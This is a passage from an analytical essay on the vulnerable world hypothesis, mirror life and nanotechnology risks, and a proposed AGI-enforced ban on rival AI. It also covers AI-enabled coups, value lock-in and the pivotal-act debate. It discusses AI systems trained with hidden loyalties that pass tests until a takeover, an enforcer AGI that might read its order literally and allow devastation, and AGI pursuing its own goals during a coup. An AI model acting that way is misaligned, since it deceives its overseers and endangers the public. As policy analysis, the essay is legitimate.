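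For "safe first strike", Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which each side could track the other's missile submarines. Neither could count on retaliating, so in a crisis both would be tempted to attack first. "Worse global warming" supposes a climate so sensitive that emissions would raise temperatures by 15 or 20 °C instead of about 3 °C. In "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment converts the planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists calculate that the chance is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. Scientists predicted that the American Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium.

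Bostrom describes the world as stabilized with respect to a vulnerability once it has changed enough to keep that vulnerability from causing a catastrophe. An anti-rival mandate could stabilize the world with respect to AGI while leaving the semi-anarchic condition in place for everything else. The enforcer would monitor AI chips, but not someone building a weapon from glass and metal in a garage. States could end their race for AGI but would have no new way to end a race for some other weapon. The few people willing to destroy civilization would still be willing. Bostrom's remedies, far more effective policing and global governance, would apply to almost any technology.

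The enforcer might not count devastation as a failure. An industrial collapse would end every AGI project, so an AI that took its order literally would have no reason to prevent a collapse it could survive.

### Objections to the hypothesis

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he responded to the common warning that guns, germs and computers let ever smaller groups do ever more damage. He wrote that he had yet to see data showing such a trend for any of these harms. He added a comment by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had looked for a trend and noted that, by one index of lethality, AK-47 rifles and nuclear weapons are about equally lethal per dollar, and that the heavier weapons need large support teams.

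Hanson may well be right about the past, but one exception would be enough to make the hypothesis true. Nobody could have predicted the Hiroshima bomb from a chart of bomb sizes that ended in 1944. Building that bomb took an enormous state programme, which fits Sandberg's observation, but a germ that spreads by itself needs no support team after its release.

Hanson also worries about basing policy on extreme cases, because it is very hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that more government would prevent against an unlikely disaster that more government would cause. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) argues that before acting on a remote possibility, people should be able to put limits on its probability and impact, and should look for other possibilities that deserve as much attention. These are good reasons for caution about worldwide surveillance, but they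 do little to support a narrow mandate, because a worldwide ban on AGI is itself a response to an extreme case.

Another objection is that inventors do not draw from the urn blindly. Each technology depends on earlier ones, and engineers usually know roughly what they are trying to build. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes mapping how possible technologies depend on one another, so that people can find the black balls early and leave them in the urn. He argues that the number of possibilities is no reason to despair, just as a car with tens of thousands of parts can be repaired by a mechanic who knows how they fit together.

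Bostrom's paper partly anticipates this objection. He suggests giving the balls different textures that hint at their colour, and tying some together so that pulling one out brings several others with it. The hypothesis survives even if the draws aren't blind, because it requires only that a ruinous technology is within reach and that people either fail to see it coming or can't stop everyone who wants it.

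Deliberate search can make a black ball easier to find. As Nielsen (2023) discusses in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a simple recipe for disaster could exist even if nature has not stumbled on it in billions of years, because nature searches at random, whereas a scientist who understands the subject can look for exactly the dangerous arrangement. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. Once they had learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark, one of them could set the planet's surface alight.

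A map of dangerous technologies would also show attackers where to look, the same dilemma Szilard faced. Mapping still seems worthwhile when the danger is many years of difficult work away, because a warning then helps the people who could stop it more than it helps an attacker.

How much reassurance people should take from surviving so far depends on what they assumed at the start. *A toy model for technological existential risk* applies a rule devised by the mathematician Laplace to Bostrom's urn. Suppose we start by treating every possible share of black balls as equally likely. After *n* harmless draws, the chance of at least one black ball in the next *m* is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). If people have made 100 major inventions safely and are about to make another 100, the chance is 100/201, or about 50%. This is not a forecast, since someone who assumed from the start that black balls were very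 rare would get a far lower figure, and the post says the model may be too naive. But it does show that a run of harmless draws is weak evidence of future safety when people plan to draw as many balls again.

### Factories that place atoms

Most products now sold as nanotechnology are fine powders, coatings or chips with very small parts. Atomically precise manufacturing would be much more ambitious. Machines the size of large molecules would bring other molecules together in exactly the right positions to bond, then join the resulting parts into larger and larger ones. Living cells do something similar when they build proteins one amino acid at a time, but these machines could work with much stronger materials and follow any design.

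*Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (Peterson, Miller and Duettmann) divides nanotechnology into four levels. The first includes ordinary chemical synthesis and biotechnology. At the second, engineers can make exact structures by getting large molecules to assemble themselves or by moving atoms mechanically. The third adds tiny productive machines, and the fourth is atomically precise manufacturing at high speed and volume. Researchers have mostly seen catastrophic risks only at the fourth level.

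The early worry was about machines that copy themselves. K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized the idea of molecular manufacturing, described the arithmetic in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. If a machine can copy itself in 1,000 seconds, and each copy does the same, the number doubles 36 times in ten hours, to about 68 billion. In under two days, the copies would outweigh the Earth unless they ran out of raw materials first. Drexler warned that tough replicators able to feed on living things could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. This became known as the "grey goo" scenario.

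In 2000, Robert Freitas, another nanotechnology researcher, estimated how quickly such machines could spread and found that the main limit was heat. Turning living matter into machines would use about 100 megajoules per kilogram, nearly all of which would end up as heat, so fast replicators could be detected by the warming they caused. Replicators slow enough to raise the world's temperature by only about 4 °C, which Freitas took to be near the threshold for immediate detection, would need around 20 months to consume the biosphere. This is far slower than in Drexler's warning, and it would give defenders time to act if they were watching for the machines and had a way to stop them.

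Drexler himself moved away from the scenario in *Safe exponential manufacturing*, a 2004 paper with Chris Phoenix. They argued that manufacturing does not require free-roaming replicators. A nanofactory could stay in one place, like a printer, and run on specially prepared chemicals, so it could not escape and feed on plants. Building a dangerous replicator would be difficult and bring little reward, and they thought governments should prohibit it. They were more worried about weapons, which would be easier to build and more likely to attract funding. Peterson and colleagues agree that deliberate abuse is a greater concern than accidents.

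The worry about weapons fits Bostrom's idea of a "safe first strike", a situation he says atomically precise manufacturing might create. A country whose factories can build more factories could multiply its arsenal within weeks. Its rivals, knowing this, might feel they had to attack while they still could. The result could be the end of civilization, even if nobody wanted that or used an AGI.

No laboratory is known to have built anything like a nanofactory. Scientists can move single atoms around on a surface, fold DNA into chosen shapes and design new proteins, but these abilities belong to the first two levels. In the early 2000s, the Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley argued that Drexler's machines could never work because their "fingers" would be too fat and sticky to place individual atoms. Drexler answered that enzymes do precise chemistry without fingers. Peterson and colleagues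 put the fourth level decades away, but they wrote before AI could do much scientific research. Atomically precise manufacturing is therefore a minor risk for the next few years, though a real possibility in the long run.

If someone built nanotechnology weapons, a mandate against AGI would not help to detect them, because the work would not show up in an enforcer's register of AI chips. Nuclear programmes need large sites that satellites can photograph. Peterson and colleagues expect that nanotechnology would need only small laboratories, small teams and equipment with many innocent uses, so monitoring it would be about as intrusive as monitoring all of biology.

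Nanofactories could probably make very powerful computers, which would bring a rival AGI closer. Under its mandate, that would be the enforcer's only reason to interfere, so it would want to stop a nanofactory from making chips but would leave the same factory free to make missiles.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Mirror life is nearer than advanced nanotechnology, and the evidence about it is much better. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. All known life uses left-handed amino acids to make proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. The shapes matter because molecules work by fitting together. "My left glove won't fit my right hand," the biologist Katarzyna Adamala told Scientific American in *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

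A mirror bacterium would be an ordinary bacterium with all these molecules reversed. Its own parts would still fit one another, so it should be able to live and divide. But the molecules that other organisms use to recognise and fight bacteria would mostly not fit it. Immune systems might fail to detect it, and many of the viruses and microbes that keep bacteria in check could not attack it. Medicines might also work poorly against it. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* reports computer simulations in which antibiotics bound less well to mirror versions of their targets.

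The mismatch would also prevent the bacterium from digesting much of the food that ordinary bacteria use, but some nutrients have no handedness. *Microbial Primer*, a short scientific guide to mirror bacteria, argues that a body whose immune system failed to respond would contain enough of these nutrients for the bacterium to grow. Even a mirror bacterium that produced no toxins could then multiply until it killed its host, in many species of animals and plants.

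Biologists used to find the same mismatch reassuring. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* reports that George Church and Ed Regis, in their book *Regenesis*, proposed mirror life as a self-contained biology that would not affect ordinary life, so factories could use it without fear of infection. According to Think Global Health, a few scientists also hoped to use mirror cells to make medicines, and their long-term goal was to create a complete mirror bacterium.

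In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues called for an end to that goal in *Confronting risks of mirror life*. The 38 scientists, from nine countries, included Church himself and people who had worked towards synthetic cells for years. Alongside the article, they published a technical report of about 300 pages, which warned that mirror organisms could spread around the world, fatally infect people and drive vulnerable plants and animals to extinction (McCarty and Moorhouse, *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*). *The story of mirror life* (2025) quotes the central conclusion that mirror bacteria and other mirror organisms "should not be created".

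Much of the danger of mirror life is still inferred from the behaviour of single molecules, and nobody can safely test it by making a mirror organism. But the warning is more credible because the people who gave it had the most to lose from it professionally.

The warning also came early. The article puts mirror bacteria at least a decade away, and RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) puts them 10 to 30 years away. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who signed the warning, thinks the timing depends on how many of the steps turn out to be hard.

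If scientists had made a mirror bacterium before anyone checked the danger, it could have been a near-perfect example of Bostrom's "surprising strangelets", because everyone involved would have acted in good faith, expecting the benefits to outweigh the harms. Now that the danger is public, the remaining risk comes from people who doubt the warning, trust their containment too much or want a weapon. The warning is also the best evidence for Ćirković's view that experts can identify a "black ball" technology before anyone invents it.

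### What scientists and governments have done since

Many scientists have accepted the warning, but some still discuss the benefits. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes symposia in Japan where researchers discussed the risks and the rules, but also mirror silk, longer-lasting antibodies and the technical steps towards a mirror organism. In July 2026, Ireland wrote in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that preventing mirror life was proving harder than one might think. Part of the difficulty is that research on single mirror molecules is useful for medicine but could also supply parts for a mirror cell.

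The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, classifies the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful. It bars federal funding for such research, and violators may lose federal life sciences grants for up to five years. But according to the policy, stopping privately funded work would require a new law. The policy also does not restrict most purely computational research, even when scientists use it to design new biological agents. Someone could therefore use a specialised AI model to design parts of a mirror cell without breaking either this policy or a ban on AGI.

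*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) explains why governments must act before the first mirror organism exists. That organism could already be impossible to contain, and there may be few reliable signs that someone is close to making one, so governments can't wait for harm to appear before tightening the rules, as they can with most technologies. Kalra and colleagues want the United States to work openly with China, and to promise not to make mirror life even if it suspects another country is doing so.

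Papers on mirror life give defences only a small role, though some research on them continues. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* proposes detecting mirror organisms by the light they give off, but such a test would only show that an organism had escaped. *Microbial Primer* argues that neither secure laboratories nor medical countermeasures could reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

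An anti-rival mandate would not directly help these efforts. If the enforcer found a laboratory assembling a mirror cell while searching for hidden chips, its order would give it no reason to stop the work or tell anyone. Adding a sentence to the order could change that, but finding such laboratories reliably would take far more.

### How a ban changes the timing

The ban would still slow dangerous inventions by preventing rival AGI. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses the term "hazardous deliverables" for dangerous technologies that advanced AI might help people develop. Thousands of AGIs working as scientists could lead to many such technologies decades sooner. In the Laplace example, if the ban cut the number of major inventions in the coming century from 100 to 50, the chance of a black ball in that century would fall from about 50% to 33%.

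Nanotechnology would probably slow down the most, because designing a nanofactory is an enormous problem that AGI would greatly help to solve. Work on mirror life would slow down less. Biologists already know which parts they need, and much of what remains is laboratory work that human scientists can do with specialised AI. Parts of biology might speed up if developers barred from building AGI turned to specialised AI instead.

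The ban would also slow work on defences. That would matter little for mirror life, though more for some other dangers, because no good defence against mirror life is in sight and the best protection is an agreement not to build it. Treaties and laws take years, so a decade of slower science would be very valuable if governments used it to put them in place.

Losing AGI's help could matter much more for nanotechnology. Peterson and colleagues point out that engineers can simulate nanomachines long before anyone can build them, which gives defenders a chance to design protections in advance. One proposal, which Drexler called an active shield, is a worldwide network of devices that would detect and stop hostile nanomachines. Designing it would be at least as hard as designing the weapons, so defenders would badly need the AGI help they had lost.

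*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1955 that the branches of technology are too intertwined for anyone to hold back just one for long. He thought that attempts to keep military science separate from open science succeed for perhaps half a decade. Nuclear weapons have spread more slowly than this suggests, since only nine states have them more than 70 years later, but they need rare materials that inspectors can track. AI chips share this feature to some extent, but mirror life does not, because its materials are available worldwide.

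Bostrom answers that delay helps even if people eventually invent everything they can. Ideally, a protection arrives before the weapon it protects against, or at least soon afterwards. He therefore recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. An anti-rival mandate slows only rival AGI and leaves to chance the order in which other technologies arrive. The market would not correct this because, as Nielsen notes, safety benefits people who have not paid for it, so companies supply too little.

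### Which should come first

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom applied the argument about order to AI. Suppose people will eventually build both superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, they have to survive it without superintelligence's help and then survive superintelligence. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it could protect them from nanotechnology. Bostrom therefore saw a reason to prefer that superintelligence come first, though he also recognised that a later arrival would leave more time to learn how to control it.

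An example with hypothetical figures shows how a narrow mandate affects this argument. Suppose that superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that all other new technologies together have a 5% chance if nothing protects people from them.

| Order of events | Calculation | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Other technologies first, then superintelligence | 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 | 14.5% |
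| Superintelligence first, and it protects people from the others | 0.10 | 10% |
| Superintelligence first, with orders only to block rivals | 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 | 14.5% |
| A ban with no AGI, during which the others arrive and the AI risk halves | 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 | 9.8% |

With a narrow mandate, people take the risk of building a superintelligence but don't get the protection that was Bostrom's reason for building it first. They end up no safer than if the other technologies had come first. In reality, the mandate could do somewhat better than this, because slower science might reduce the 5%, or worse, because a ban that lasts for centuries leaves more time for something to go wrong.

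In this example, the ban with no AGI does slightly better than a protective superintelligence, but only because the delay makes AI much safer. The ban comes out ahead only if the delay cuts the AI risk from 10% to less than about 5.3%, and whether it could depends on alignment research. People who think the AI risk is far above 10%, as MIRI does, have much more to gain from delay and much less reason to worry about the other 5%.

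### The enforcer's own nanomachines

In the best-known illustration of the mandate, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that melts GPU farms with nanomachines. This AI would enforce a ban on one dangerous technology by creating another that the ban does not cover.

The machines would also be risky, because they would have to work in the open air for years and the easiest way to make enough of them would be to let them copy themselves. Such a machine would be very close to the free-roaming replicator that Phoenix and Drexler wanted governments to prohibit. A mistake in its design could cause harm even if the AI meant well.

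An enforcer that relied on inspectors and chip registers would not need nanomachines. But if Yudkowsky is right that only a very powerful act can stop every rival, any enforcer acting alone would probably need some technology that nobody else has. Using that technology would prove to every government that it works. If the enforcer used nanomachines, it would also leave samples everywhere, which an army's engineers could collect from the air and try to copy. Since the copies would not be AGIs, the enforcer would have no orders to stop them.

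## Seizure of power and value lock-in by the controllers of the permitted AGI

Attackers with legal AI, repressive governments and dangerous inventions would threaten people with or without an anti-rival mandate. The mandate itself creates one more danger, because if it succeeds, a few people will control the world's only AGI, which will have orders to stop anyone else from getting one.

If several countries had AGIs of similar strength, a group that tried to seize power with one of them would face opponents with equally capable AI. The mandate blocks those rival AGIs because any of them might be a system that nobody can control. Armies, courts, voters and nuclear weapons could still restrain the controllers of a weak enforcer for years. They would be much less effective against the kind of enforcer Yudkowsky thinks necessary, which could shut down data centres in any country against its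 government's will.

The controllers of an AGI ordered only to block rivals could still use it to stage a coup, because they can change its instructions whenever they want. Engineers could try to build an AGI whose instructions nobody can change, but then nobody could correct a mistake in them or end the ban. Some person or group therefore has to be able to change the instructions, and everyone else has to trust them with that power.

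To rule permanently, the controllers would have to take power and then keep it. There have been many coups, but nobody has yet made a regime permanent, so the case that AGI would make permanent rule possible rests almost entirely on argument.

### How a small group could seize power

Coup plotters and repressive rulers have always needed the help of soldiers and officials, who might refuse. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could remove this need and let a handful of people, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They described three routes.

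A head of state or military commander could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. AI short of AGI, which the mandate allows, already does some of this work for governments that automate surveillance, but replacing commanders and senior officials would probably take an AGI. The mandate therefore makes this route harder for every would-be dictator except the controllers. They might also have a force ready to use, since an enforcer that can disable a guarded data centre could disable a parliament or an army headquarters in much the same way.

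People who build AI could instead give it a hidden loyalty, training it to pass every test and follow ordinary orders until the moment came to help them take over. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, a disloyal system could pass the loyalty on without further human help. Under the mandate, inspectors would have only one AGI to examine and could give it all their attention. But if they missed a hidden loyalty, no other AGI could oppose the coup.

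The last route is exclusive access to strong capabilities. If nobody else had a comparable AI, a few senior people in an AI project or a government could use theirs to design weapons, plan strategy, persuade people and break into computers until they were strong enough to take over. In a competitive industry, another developer might catch up within months. The mandate's whole purpose is to prevent anyone from catching up, so this is the route it makes easiest.

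Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommended that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that auditors look for hidden loyalties, that several groups have access to the strongest AI, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. An anti-rival mandate makes the last protection impossible for AGI because it allows only one AGI.

A coup would also bring back part of the risk the mandate is supposed to remove. The plotters would have to give the enforcer control of weapons and sideline the people who normally oversee it, probably in a hurry and in secret. Engineers might have tested the system for years on finding hidden data centres but never on running a country. If it had goals of its own, the coup would make them much easier to pursue.

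### How AGI could make power last

Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values or rulers governs the future and nobody can change that. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the most detailed argument that AGI would make this possible. It defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, and it does not assume superintelligence. It argues that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution run by such AGIs and let it defend itself, the institution could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

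An institution meant to lock in its founders' values would first have to remember exactly what they wanted. Writing preserves only part of this, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a new technology. An AGI could learn the founders' views in detail, and the institution could store that AGI and consult it whenever a new question arose.

The institution could also protect the stored AGI from damage by keeping many copies and using the majority version wherever they differ. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of being wrong. With three copies, the chance that most are wrong is about 0.03%. With eleven, it is less than one in two billion. This works only if the errors are independent, so the institution would keep the copies in different parts of the world, where no single earthquake or fire could destroy them all.

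Keeping the AGIs loyal is harder because they have to learn about a changing world, and what they learn might alter their goals. For important decisions, the institution could restart the original AGI, which has had no chance to change, and explain the situation to it. It could also brief several copies in different ways and let them discuss the answer. It could periodically reset ordinary AI workers to an earlier state, and have less experienced copies check the work of more experienced ones. If some argument kept changing the AGIs' minds, the institution could stop them from hearing it. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy or all technological progress.

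Finally, the institution would have to survive its enemies. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list the main causes of instability in past governments and explain how AGI could remove each one. An anti-rival mandate would already do part of the work:

| What destabilised past governments | How an AGI-based institution could avoid it | What the mandate contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers, which ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years | It dominates every other power | No other power has an AGI |
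| Leaders who aged and died, leaving successors with other views | AGIs do not age, and copies can replace any that are lost | Nothing directly, though controllers could order research on ageing |
| New technology that favoured new ideas, as printing helped Protestantism | It keeps its lead or stops the research | The enforcer blocks rival AGI, the likeliest threat to its lead |
| Soldiers or officials who rebelled or stood aside | Loyal AGIs do their jobs | The only AGI answers to the controllers |

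The institution could even assign an AGI to watch each person. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight Nvidia A100 chips, which together probably do at least as much computation as a human brain. At that price, watching 8 billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times world output. If the price fell a hundredfold, the total would be $7 trillion a year, which a rich world government could afford. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman doubt that an institution would need this much surveillance. It might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating an institution of similar strength, or leaving to settle space beyond its reach.

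They add that such an institution might have to ban every AI better than its own, because its loyal AGIs could not reliably supervise a more capable system. Such a ban is very close to an anti-rival mandate. Controllers who wanted to rule forever and controllers who only wanted to prevent extinction would both want it, so outsiders could not tell the two apart by watching them enforce it.

### Where the argument is weak

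This whole argument depends on people learning to align AGI. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that would be easier for a dominant institution than for a company in a race, because the institution could use slow and expensive methods without losing to a competitor. They expect misaligned AI to rule instead if alignment fails, which would not resolve the concern about lock-in.

They are less sure that AGIs would keep the same goals over very long periods. They know of no convincing reason why stable goals would be impossible, but cannot rule out every way goals might drift. Any institution willing to think hard about ethics might also end up with similar values wherever it started, which would make its founders' choices matter less. A highly centralised world might also have a software flaw that could bring down the whole system.

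Death may also have restrained dictators less than people often assume. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. That fits poorly with Caplan's view that succession was the main weakness of the Soviet and Chinese regimes. However, the average dictator rules one country and faces many enemies. If AGI removed those enemies, ageing could become the main thing that ends a dictatorship, and curing ageing would then matter much more.

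In a 2021 post, Holden Karnofsky called lock-in one of the weakest points in his case that this could be the most important century in history (Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*). He had no in-depth technical report to support it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have since supplied much of the missing detail, but they argue only that lock-in is feasible and say little about how likely it is. They are convincing about storing information but much less convincing about how AGIs would behave over a million years, which nobody can test. Still, whether such a regime lasted a thousand years or a million would make little difference to the people living under it.

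The philosopher William MacAskill goes further in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), arguing that lock-in is fairly likely. He examines events that could change the value of the future for about as long as civilization lasts. He estimates that this century will remove about a third of the uncertainty (more precisely, the variance) in how valuable the future will be, and that most of this reduction will come from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The estimate is a personal judgment, not a calculation. He expects such lasting effects for two main reasons. New technology would remove limits, such as death, that have kept people from controlling the future, and other changes, such as one power's dominance over all the rest, would leave fewer events that could disrupt their plans. He also thinks that some people would probably use this control once they had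 it, since rulers have often tried to entrench themselves and their beliefs. For example, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. Rulers with AGI would have the same motives and could entrench themselves and their beliefs much more effectively.

### Lock-in on purpose

MacAskill describes how a dominant power could lock in its values. It would write a constitution, train an AGI to enforce it, and make every military and police robot obey that AGI. It would store copies of the original AGI in many places and reload them from time to time to check that later versions still interpreted the constitution the same way. He compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means, instead of leaving the Supreme Court to interpret it.

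The constitution could be good, but a dictator could use the same method. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s training an AGI to imitate him closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. A later dictator might not need to frighten people. If most new minds were AIs, or parents could choose their children's preferences, the regime could create a population that sincerely approved of it.

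An enforcer's controllers would not have all these technologies at first. But they would have the only AGI, and under the mandate nobody could stop them from using it to develop life extension, loyal robots or new kinds of mind.

MacAskill accepts that a dictator could still decide to give up power or think seriously about what is right, but thinks it unlikely. Moral progress often comes from having to defend one's views against people who disagree, and a world dictator would never have to meet any. People who seize power are also more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic.

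### Lock-in by default

The controllers could also end up ruling permanently without ever deciding to, through a mechanism MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". A world government that can count on ten years in power uses them to secure the next twenty, then uses those to secure the next forty. It never needs to plan beyond the next period.

Suppose, for example, that the controllers reconsider every ten years whether to hand over power, with a 20% chance each time that they will. The chance that they are still in control after a century is about 11%, and it keeps falling after that. Now suppose that they use each decade to strengthen their position, so that the chance of a handover halves each time, to 10%, then 5% and so on. The chance that they never hand over power is then about 65%, although they began just as willing to.

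Each delay in handing over power could seem reasonable. Controllers who believe in democracy may worry that whoever comes next will be a fascist. As MacAskill points out, refusing to lock in your values can look reckless when your opponents might lock in theirs. Controllers who do not want to decide the future's values can also postpone the handover while they look for a better process, and no deadline would force them to finish.

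The ban could become permanent in the same way. Researchers may never be able to prove that a superintelligence would be safe, so a cautious council would always have a reason to renew the ban. Its members would also have a selfish reason, since they would lose their special position when the ban ended. By the time they considered renewal, they would already have paid for the inspectors, the chip registers and the monitoring. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that once a society has covered such fixed costs, making its institutions much more stable may be cheap.

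Value lock-in could happen without a dictator. A world institution run by well-meaning people would still lack outside competitors to expose its mistakes, and MacAskill warns that an agreement on a few minimal norms could gradually lead to a much more thorough lock-in. If humanity can achieve most of its potential only with AGI, a permanent ban would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, even if everyone lived comfortably under it. Someone who believes that no one can ever control a superintelligence would consider the same ban a success.

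### Soares's defence

People who favour pivotal acts have considered this danger. Nate Soares, then the executive director of MIRI, replied in 2022 that a competent worldwide collaboration would ideally manage the arrival of AGI, but that none existed, so the job of preventing a catastrophe would fall to whoever was closest. He did not want to give the job to a committee because he thought institutions run by committees perform badly.

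But Soares agreed that a small group should not decide how the future goes. He thought the group should protect the future without imposing its own values on it. He asked readers to imagine that the ancient Romans had made their morals permanent. People today would make the same mistake if they locked in their own, whether the choice came from a company, a government or everyone now alive.

He therefore wanted the group to end the immediate danger from AGI before making any lasting decisions. Once nobody was about to destroy the world, people could take as long as they needed to study the options. The group would then pass the larger questions to a process that left room for moral growth. He deliberately did not specify the process because he wanted people to think about how to decide, and because readers tend to treat any detailed proposal as one more political programme.

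Soares gave several reasons for optimism. Scientists have a good record of solving problems that look hard, and they would have plenty of time. Alignment researchers had already made progress on how to hand over such decisions, and he thought the problem did not look especially difficult because there are many careful ways to approach it. All the serious researchers he knew of were trying to avoid imposing their own values on the future. Most people would do worse by their own standards if they locked in their present morals, and he expected those who understood this to be more willing and able to save the world.

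Soares's most important claim was that competence and restraint go together. A group would have to be far more capable and sensible than most to align an AGI and end the danger without killing everyone. He thought such a group would also be more likely to see the moral hazard and give up its power.

A reckless group is more likely to make a fatal mistake with its AGI, so the groups that succeed should be more careful, on average, than all the groups that try. But skill at alignment is skill at making an AI do what someone wants, which is as useful to a tyrant as to anyone else. Supporters of a narrow mandate also hope that giving the AI a single task will make it easier to build safely. If they are right, a less competent and less careful group could succeed.

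The people who build the enforcer may not control it. In June 1945, a group of Manhattan Project scientists led by James Franck urged the American government to demonstrate the atomic bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan. Two months later, the government bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki without a demonstration. The researchers Soares described may be sincere, but a government could take their AGI from them, and they would eventually retire. Their beliefs before gaining power are weak evidence of how their successors would use it.

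Soares also thought that it should not matter who does the job, because everyone who does it properly should reach the same result. One critic replied that human values cannot be expected to converge on a single point. If that is right, the choice of process partly determines the result. A process that gives every living adult one vote may lead to a different future from one that also represents animals, digital minds or people not yet born. Another reader raised the harder problem that people's freedom to choose any future includes the freedom to choose torture. Whoever sets up the process will have some influence on the result, and the realistic aim is to keep that influence small and easy to undo.

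Soares gives good reasons why controllers should hand over power but only weak reasons to expect that they will. An anti-rival mandate makes the problem worse because it adopts only part of his plan. It requires the enforcer to end the danger from other AGIs but does not require anyone to hand over later decisions.

### Critch's warning and Yudkowsky's reply

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Critch thinks that plans of this kind do harm long before anyone has an AGI. A team that intended to shut down every other AGI project by hacking, tiny robots, media campaigns or threats would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Other institutions would refuse to work with the team, and as it grew, its members would start to suspect one another of disloyalty. Once the team had a powerful technology, it would feel pressure to use it before competitors could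 defend themselves. Fear would make the competitors race harder and take more risks.

This is also a reason to doubt Soares's claim about restraint, because a team that recruits people for their willingness to override everyone else would later have to rely on the same people to give up power. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that the head of such a company would have to wonder whether an employee might steal the AGI on a thumb drive and use it against the company for some greater good.

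Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to shut down dangerous AI in an emergency by destroying its hardware, such as non-nuclear devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but that AGI developers should not be the ones planning to build them. Developers could instead show their most alarming results to influential outsiders, who would then help regulate the technology. His example of a better outcome is a much more secure internet with a network of pulse emitters that shut down any equipment running rogue AI. Several states and companies would each build part of it.

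In reply, Yudkowsky asked who would run the emitters and monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He also asked who would control the drones if the plan was to use them to kill uncooperative leaders, and how anyone could be sure that the resulting world dictatorship would stay friendly to its citizens.

Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a plan can directly cause less harm yet leave people in more danger overall. When American regulators blocked covid tests early in the pandemic, they prevented harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, extra layers of approval could slow down the most careful AGI developer while a careless one caught up. Another commenter replied that people who look for one decisive act tend to overlook small measures that together could change the outcome.

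Yudkowsky is right that somebody has to control the switch, but it matters a great deal how many people do. If each of twenty governments controlled the emitters on its own territory, none would have a worldwide weapon, but any of them could leave its emitters off and shelter a secret AGI project. A single enforcer would prevent that, but its controllers could then act against anyone, so making the system more reliable at stopping AGI everywhere also makes it more useful to someone who wants to seize power.

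MIRI later proposed a treaty, which brings it closer to Critch's view of who should act, although the treaty's main aim is a long halt rather than a distributed network.

### Safeguards on the controllers

The most reliable safeguard is to permit no AGI at all, as in the MIRI treaty. If people do build an enforcer, they could share control of it, publish its instructions, let outsiders audit it and give the arrangement an expiry date.

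Shared control makes it harder for one faction to take over. The plan for an international AGI project described earlier would share control through kill switches and by splitting the weights between countries. But under an anti-rival mandate, switching off the AGI also stops enforcement of the ban. A leader who saw a colleague quietly gathering power might hesitate for weeks, afraid that hidden projects would restart. The switch would be more credible if human inspectors and chip controls could maintain the ban for some time without the AGI.

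Sharing control also does little to protect people outside the group. If the founding members agreed to rule the world together, they could each choose not to use their kill switches. Members that distrust one another are less likely to make such an agreement, which is a good reason to include governments with opposing interests. MacAskill suggests that two countries could also sign a treaty enforced by AGI, after verifying that every military and police AI in both countries would obey the treaty. Verifying this would require researchers to understand an AGI's inner workings in great detail, which he thinks is possible in principle.

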